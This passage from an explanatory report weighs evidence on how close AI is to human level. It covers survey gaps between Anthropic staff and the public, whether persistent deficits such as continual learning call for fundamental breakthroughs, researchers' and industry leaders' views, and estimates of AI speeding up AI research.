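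IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report that draws on Business Insider, mentions other differences. Anthropic's staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before their release, while Americans in general are more likely to do manual or service work. In the survey, staff expected on average that AI would be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%, a gap of 47 percentage points. US workers in computing, engineering and science expected 33%, and those of them who regularly use AI expected 40%. Comparing staff only with regular AI users in these similar jobs is a rough way to account for the differences, and it still leaves a gap of 35 points.

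Access to unreleased models could partly explain why staff expect faster progress than the public does. TecnoAndroid doubts this, because staff with that access should also have a higher opinion of what AI can do today, and they mostly don't. But staff may have taken "today" to mean publicly available models. If they had already seen the next model do better, they could agree with the public about current models and still have good reason to expect faster progress.

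The effect of self-interest is harder to measure and isn't limited to the staff. Anthropic sells AI and published the survey ten days before it filed for its public offering. It also wrote the questions, although Morning Consult collected the public's answers. The gap may therefore come as much from the staff's enthusiasm as from the public's caution.

Workers also have a stake in the question, because they may prefer not to believe that a machine could replace them. But some evidence suggests that wishful thinking is not the main influence on their views. In a separate survey of Americans, Anthropic found that people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job losses than those with a high-school education or less. The postgraduates' work overlaps more with what AI does, so they had more reason to deny the threat.

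People can also think that AI is good at something and still not want it to do their job. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that about 75% of Americans rated AI at least as good as humans at research, but that on most tasks a majority didn't want it involved in their own work. A worker asked what AI *could* do might answer partly with what she would like it to do, and so give a low estimate that has little to do with what AI is unable to do.

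### Whether people think AGI already exists

Representative polls asking the public when they expect AGI are hard to find, though Cybernews has put the question to researchers, some of whom said that AGI already existed. The nearest figures for the public are about sentience, the capacity to have feelings. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues report in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025) that one in five US adults in 2023 believed some AI systems were already sentient. The median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. A system could have either sentience or the ability to do a human's work without the other, so these answers don't show when the public expects AGI.

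Opinions about how fast AI is developing are also a poor substitute for judgments of what it still cannot do. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Yet according to Axios' commentary *Behind the Curtain* (2026), most people find AI only modestly useful and see it as something like a cleverer Google search.

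People can hold both opinions without contradiction, because AI could disrupt their lives long before it reaches human level. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the pollsters' reporters that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. Such trucks would threaten his job even if they could do nothing else, so his worry isn't evidence of how far away he thinks human-level AI is.

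## Whether visible deficits show that fundamental breakthroughs are needed

How soon driverless trucks fill Interstate 35 depends partly on whether engineers can get there by improving existing systems or need a new idea. The same is true of every gap between current AI and human-level AI. Two people can agree on what AI can't yet do and still give dates for human-level AI that are decades apart, because one expects improvements to existing methods to close every gap, while the other thinks at least one gap requires a fundamental breakthrough.

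### What counts as a breakthrough

They may also mean different things by the word, as the reasoning models of 2024 show. Earlier language models started answering as soon as they had read a question. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to write out a long chain of private reasoning before answering. The training rewarded attempts that reached the right answer, so the model got better at trying an approach, checking it and starting again.

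Years of building larger models had barely raised scores on the first ARC-AGI test before OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, solved most of the puzzles, so this improvement didn't come just from building a bigger model. But o3 used familiar methods. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, was decades old, and people had been asking language models to reason step by step since 2022.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) sorts advances into three sizes. "Business-as-usual" research and engineering makes steady, incremental gains. A "standard breakthrough" is an advance about as large as the first reasoning models. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the whole field, as happened when researchers began training Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, on huge amounts of text.

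People who reserve the word "breakthrough" for paradigm shifts will say that AI got from GPT-4o to o3 without one, while people who count standard breakthroughs will say that it needed one and got it within the year. The two groups agree about what happened and could easily agree about when human-level AI will arrive.

People may also change what they call a breakthrough after a problem is solved. Early in 2024, a researcher looking at the ARC scores could reasonably have said that the puzzles needed a new idea. Once o3 had solved most of them, a colleague could reply that o3 was only reinforcement learning on a language model. To settle the argument, they would have had to agree beforehand on what would count as a new idea.

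### Requirements that nobody foresaw

One argument that fundamental breakthroughs are needed is based on the history of driverless cars, chess and exams. As machines improved, people kept discovering requirements they hadn't foreseen. There is no sign that they have found the last one, so human-level AI probably has requirements that nobody has thought of yet. Existing methods therefore won't be enough.

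The argument is reasonable except for its last step. The record of surprises is evidence that there are more requirements than people think, but it doesn't show that any of them needs a new idea, because each might take only a week of ordinary engineering.

A defender of the argument can reply that the number matters because a single hard requirement is enough to hold everything up. If there are *u* undiscovered requirements, and each independently has a probability *q* of needing a breakthrough, the chance that at least one does is

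$$1-(1-q)^u$$

With 20 undiscovered requirements, this is 18% if *q* is 1% and 64% if *q* is 5%. The argument can therefore reach its conclusion, but only with an estimate of *q*, which a count of past surprises doesn't provide. To estimate *q*, someone would have to check how many of those surprises needed a new idea to fix.

The requirements aren't independent either. Training models to reason improved their mathematics, programming and puzzle-solving together. If the 20 requirements come from four independent weaknesses, each with a 5% chance of needing a breakthrough, the probability that at least one breakthrough is needed drops from 64% to 19%.

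### Deficits that persist

A better argument looks at what happens to a deficit after people have noticed it:

1. Developers have greatly improved their systems over several generations, but a particular deficit has hardly changed.
2. If existing methods could fix the deficit, those improvements should have reduced it.
3. The deficit therefore probably needs a new idea.

A worked example with invented numbers shows why persistence is stronger evidence than novelty. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that human-level AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and she then notices a deficit she hadn't seen before. Systems short of human level lack many things in any case, so she was 95% likely to notice a new one if a breakthrough is needed and 85% likely if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

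$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.85} \approx 0.53$$

The same calculation gives very different answers for other discoveries:

| What she learns | How likely if a breakthrough is needed | How likely if not | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a deficit she hadn't noticed | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| A deficit didn't shrink over several generations | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| A deficit didn't shrink, but developers hardly worked on it | 60% | 45% | 57% |
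| The deficit did shrink | 40% | 85% | 32% |

Anyone who already knows that a system is well short of human level should expect the tenth newly noticed deficit almost as much as the first. Ten such deficits therefore wouldn't be independent pieces of evidence that fundamental breakthroughs are needed. If they were, they would raise the probability to 75%.

The third row matters in practice because developers ignore some deficits for years. Khoja and Hiscott think the leading companies' models handled sound poorly in 2025 mainly because the companies had other priorities. They point out that Sesame AI, a small company that makes voice companions, had built much better voice models the previous winter. Known methods could therefore already reduce a deficit that had persisted at the large companies.

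In April 2025, a poster on an internet forum predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent at the start of 2030. One reason was that every model from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 had scored roughly zero on ARC-AGI-2, which the poster took as a sign that progress toward AGI was slow. Sixteen months after the test came out, the best reported score was 92.5%.

The author had described the test as a low bar that systems well short of AGI might clear within a few years, given some innovation. Even a score of 100% would not have shown that a system was AGI. By the author's own standard, the later results are only a step toward AGI. The claim that AGI needs deep scientific discoveries was a separate item on a long list of reasons, and the puzzle results don't refute it.

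The mistake was to judge the pace of progress from a series of zero scores. Someone in the discussion pointed out that the test's designers had picked puzzles that models failed, so such a series was likely whether or not solving the puzzles required a breakthrough. The 15% in the table would be much too low for this case.

The inference that a new idea was needed holds up better. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose sharply with reasoning models, after enlarging older models had barely raised them. Anyone who counts reasoning models as a new idea can say that the deficit needed one. But OpenAI had already released one, o1-preview, seven months before the forum post. So a person can be right that a persistent deficit needs a new idea and still be quite wrong about how long the deficit will last.

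### Barriers that fell

People who expect human-level AI soon point out that critics have repeatedly named something AI supposedly couldn't do, and AI has then done it without a paradigm shift. They conclude that the remaining barriers will be overcome in the same way.

New examples came from mathematics in autumn 2026. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each said one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. This conjecture, which computer scientists had relied on for about 25 years, says that some problems are so hard that a computer can solve them only by trying nearly every possible answer. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Inc. Russia, the proof ran to more than 17 million lines in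 a language that lets a computer check each step, and it had passed a series of independent technical checks by 27 November. The exponential time hypothesis result had not yet been independently reviewed, and the institute that awards the million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis had not accepted the proof.

A simple rule from probability theory shows how far such a record can take the argument. Suppose that *n* barriers have fallen out of *n*, that the remaining ones are of the same kind, and that we started with no idea how likely a barrier was to fall. The chance that the next *m* all fall is then

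$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After nine barriers have been overcome without a failure, the chance of overcoming the next one is 91%, but the chance of overcoming all of the next five is 67%, and all of the next 20, 33%. A perfect record therefore leaves a lot of doubt if many barriers remain, and the history of unforeseen requirements is a reason to think that many do.

The barriers also probably differ in kind. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that work. There is no comparable automatic check for whether a model has run a department well for a year. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the exponential time hypothesis, told The Standard that the same researchers used to both solve problems and explain the solutions. He now expects AI to take over much or most of the solving, leaving people to verify and explain. If so, AI's success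 at one part of a mathematician's work is a poor guide to its ability at the rest, at least for a while.

### "We just need X"

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023) and the discussion that follows it, the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen criticises the idea that AI has nearly everything it needs and "we just need X", where X might be memory or better planning. This idea is tempting when most of the barriers seem to have fallen.

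In one comment he applies similar reasoning to search engines. Somebody who ignored how a search engine works could say that computers once couldn't write a poem, and that now a few keystrokes produce an excellent one. The computer would seem to have gained a major ability, although a person wrote the poem. He thinks people make this mistake when they extrapolate from something as vague as "has capabilities". Without knowing exactly which abilities a model has, nobody can subtract them from human abilities and be confident that only X is left.

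The name of an ability may also describe only outward behavior. Benson-Tilsen considers drawing analogies one outward sign of understanding, so a model that draws them may lack whatever produces them in people. He adds that developers train models on short tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest for people to judge, so the models look more capable than they are.

A commenter, Raemon, replied that current models already have basically all the tools a moderately smart person uses to come up with new ideas. In his view, they mainly lack the habit of noticing when their work is shallow and the persistence to follow a long plan. He thinks they already have some of each and expects training on many varied tasks to supply enough. Benson-Tilsen rejected Raemon's premise. He thinks nearly all human intelligence is already present in a child, who has to construct a picture of the world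 from scratch, and that people overlook this when they compare models with clever adults.

Another commenter, Max H, argued that there can't be very many separate hard problems left, because evolution solved them all by a crude search. This puts an upper limit on their difficulty, but a loose one, since evolution had a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years to search.

Vladimir Nesov gave a more testable reply. He wrote that recent advances have given researchers many new parts to experiment with, and that people can discover a lot by tinkering before they understand what they are doing. He said the chance of reaching AGI this way should start to fall if, for instance, a year or two passed without a significant breakthrough. Reasoning models arrived 14 months after the post, so by that test he had no reason to lower his estimate.

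Benson-Tilsen found it frustrating when people asked him to name something specific that models wouldn't do. When the researcher Ryan Greenblatt pressed him, he gave three tests. An AI would have to come up with many mathematical concepts of its own that mathematicians find as interesting as human ones, do insightful science on its own, or match the language models of the time with 1/300 of the training data. For the third test, he ruled out training a small model on the inner workings of a large one, because the large one would already have used the data.

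The results of 2026 come closest to the first two. The mathematical breakthroughs are mostly proofs and disproofs, which need not introduce a concept that other people will use. Inc. Russia describes an 83-page paper in which the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran and GPT-6 Astra set out a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity. That looks more like a new concept, but the model worked on it with a physicist, and other physicists are still debating it. None of this clearly meets Benson-Tilsen's tests, though his position looks harder to defend than in 2023, when he put the chance of AGI within about 10 to 15 years at 3% to 10%.

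### The case that one breakthrough is enough

Khoja and Hiscott think AGI may need only a breakthrough in continual learning, along with ordinary research on everything else. Benson-Tilsen distrusts conclusions of this form, but Khoja and Hiscott reach theirs by examining the deficits one at a time, using the ten abilities in the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Khoja.

| Deficit | Evidence in October 2025 | What they thought it needed |
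|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On part of a spatial test, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8% and people 88.9% | Business as usual |
| Intuitive physics | The best models were barely better than chance at spotting impossible events in videos | Probably business as usual |
| Memory for spaces | GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%, still below the average person | Business as usual |
| Inventing facts | GPT-5 did so on over 30% of difficult factual questions, and Claude models far less often | Business as usual |
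| Long-term memory storage | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | A standard breakthrough |

For most rows, Khoja and Hiscott's reason is that scores were rising quickly or that one company had already done much better than another. Their argument is weakest for intuitive physics, where scores hadn't moved much and they relied on the observation that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who then worked at Meta, had argued that this ability might need more fundamental advances.

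They also suspected that models struggled with visual puzzles mostly because they had trouble seeing them, not reasoning about them. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when they got the puzzles as text. An engineer had found that enlarging ARC puzzles, without changing their logic, made models do much worse.

Later developments mostly support their view. When they wrote, models were still below human level on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and scores on the second set passed 80% within five months. Visual perception also caused most of the few mistakes the best models still made on the elementary questions from Kelly and colleagues. Progress has been least obvious in long-term memory storage, the one ability they thought required a breakthrough.

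Khoja forecasts a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% on their scale by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Memory storage is worth 10% of the total, so a model can't pass 95% without earning more than half the marks for it. His forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance that developers will largely solve memory storage in a little over three years. He gives reasons to think this is possible, but he has no trend to extrapolate from because the memory storage score had stayed at zero.

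### Continual learning

A language model learns during training, when its developers adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its answers. They normally stop adjusting the weights before release, so a user can correct the same mistake every day for a month without changing the model.

A model can reread the whole history of a job before each answer, or it can keep notes and look them up. Suppose a job produces 20,000 words of relevant experience a day and a model can read a million words at once. The model can then read the full history of up to 50 working days. If the history is condensed into notes a tenth as long, the model can cover 500 days, but details have to be discarded before it is clear which ones will matter.

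A more direct solution is to keep adjusting the model's weights while it is in use. But neural networks tend to lose some of what they learned before when they train on new material. Users would also teach the model errors and bad habits along with useful lessons, and the company would have to keep testing it for safety as it changed.

Researchers disagree about how new the solution has to be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an August 2025 interview that Khoja and Hiscott quote that there were "lots of ideas that are very close to the ideas we have now", including updating a model's weights as it reads. Nick Tarleton, replying to Benson-Tilsen, saw no reason to rule out a clever method of continuous training that required relatively little new thinking. Neither gave evidence that such a method worked.

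The problem was still open in May 2026. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that today's systems are strong at code and mathematics but still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. He also thought he would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. Patel's complaint in November that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor suggests the deficit remained.

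Engineering workarounds can fix some failures that look like a lack of memory, at least in short games. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended on OpenAI's memory features.

"Continual learning" may also refer to several problems. A new employee remembers facts, acquires skills, works out which lessons apply elsewhere and forgets outdated instructions. A method that enabled AI systems to remember facts could leave the other problems unsolved, and developers might discover that only after deploying it.

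### What researchers say

Surveys of AI researchers usually find majorities who think existing methods aren't enough, but the questions differ. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had 24 experienced researchers review the field between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and surveyed another 475 people. Fortune (2025) reported that more than three quarters agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The failings the panel identified include weak long-term planning, gaps in causal reasoning and an inability to learn continuously, according to The Decoder.

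That question was about scaling, so someone who expected AGI to come from a series of standard breakthroughs, or even from steady improvements to training, could agree with the statement and still expect AGI soon. Many respondents had also had little time to use reasoning models.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who contributed to the AAAI report, gave a technical reason for doubt in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. Current methods train large "feedforward circuits", in which information passes through a fixed series of stages in one direction. He thinks these circuits represent concepts so badly that they have to be enormous even to approximate one, and that the approximations have gaps. He cites ordinary Go players who have found ways to beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. A possible answer is that reasoning models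 write down intermediate steps and read them back, so they can run the circuit thousands of times on one problem. Doing so eases the limit on the number of stages, but it doesn't show that the models represent concepts well.

Some respondents to the same survey pointed to benchmark scores that had levelled off and to OpenAI's failure to release GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 a few months later, and scores on several of the hardest benchmarks have since risen sharply. Russell's argument has held up better because it doesn't depend on benchmark scores or on GPT-5's release.

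In its survey of October 2026, Cybernews asked more directly whether AGI would take a fundamental discovery. Playtech.ro reports that 52.4% of the 103 researchers thought it would, 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. For superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts, 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. With so few respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. The drop from three quarters to a half doesn't show a change of opinion, because Cybernews asked different people a different question.

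In the survey, 66% of respondents said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental discovery, so at least 18% must have given both answers. If those respondents were consistent, they didn't think AGI already existed, and so expected both the missing discovery and AGI itself within five years.

### What the leaders of the field say

LeCun, the best-known critic of current methods, said early in 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models, according to Fortune. In May 2026, by then at AMI Labs, he argued that such models aren't intelligent at all, because real intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training, The Decoder reports. Games without instructions, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, are meant to test this ability, and GPT-6 Astra later did very well on them. LeCun could fairly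 reply that its developers had trained it on a vast range of similar problems, but he would then need to say which problem is new enough to count.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named memory as a key missing ability in August 2025. Nine months later he said that AGI was possible within five years. Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026, amid the run of scientific results, Hassabis's colleague Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

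Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also talked about memory, but as a feature customers want. OpenAI's larger plan is to build an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its claim of "strong progress". By September 2026, Amodei was worried enough about the pace to call for the whole industry to slow down. Both men can expect rapid progress without believing that existing methods are sufficient, because each company now uses AI to work on new ones.

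All these people have an interest in the answer. Hassabis, Legg, Altman and Amodei work for companies that sell the current kind of AI, and LeCun is developing an alternative to it.

### Whether needing a breakthrough means a long wait

A new idea might take decades to find, but AI could shorten the search. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress at Anthropic has doubled in pace, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's study used a similar measure and found only a small increase.

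Suppose that human-level AI needs one new idea, and that at the old pace researchers had a 10% chance of finding it each year.

| Effect of AI on the search | Chance of finding the idea within five years |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Doubles the speed of testing ideas, which is half the work | 50% |
| Makes the whole search 1.4 times faster | 52% |
| Makes the whole search twice as fast | 65% |

The number of missing ideas matters more than the pace of research. If human-level AI needed three ideas of this kind, and researchers looked for all of them at once, the chance of finding all three within five years would be 7% at the old pace and 28% at double that pace.

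It is also unclear whether METR's figure applies to new ideas, because it measures how fast scores rise on tasks with clear answers. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but according to Infobae, METR's researchers weren't confident in this conclusion and had changed their minds about possible obstacles several times during the study.

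Patel raised a more basic objection in 2025, that systems without a child's ability to learn wouldn't discover how to build AGI. But a search can produce an ability that the searcher lacks. Evolution, which Max H called "an extremely dumb optimization process" in his reply to Benson-Tilsen, produced animals that learn. Models that can't learn a job have also reportedly solved problems that generations of mathematicians could not solve. Patel had largely dropped the objection by November 2026, because AI research seemed to him to resemble the mathematics that models do best.

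The resemblance is weaker for continual learning than for most of AI research. A computer can check a proof in hours, but the obvious way to find out whether a model can learn a job over three months is to give it a job for three months. Researchers can run many such trials at once, and they may find shorter tests that predict the result. Until they have one they trust, they can complete only about four successive rounds of trials a year, however quickly AI suggests what to try next.
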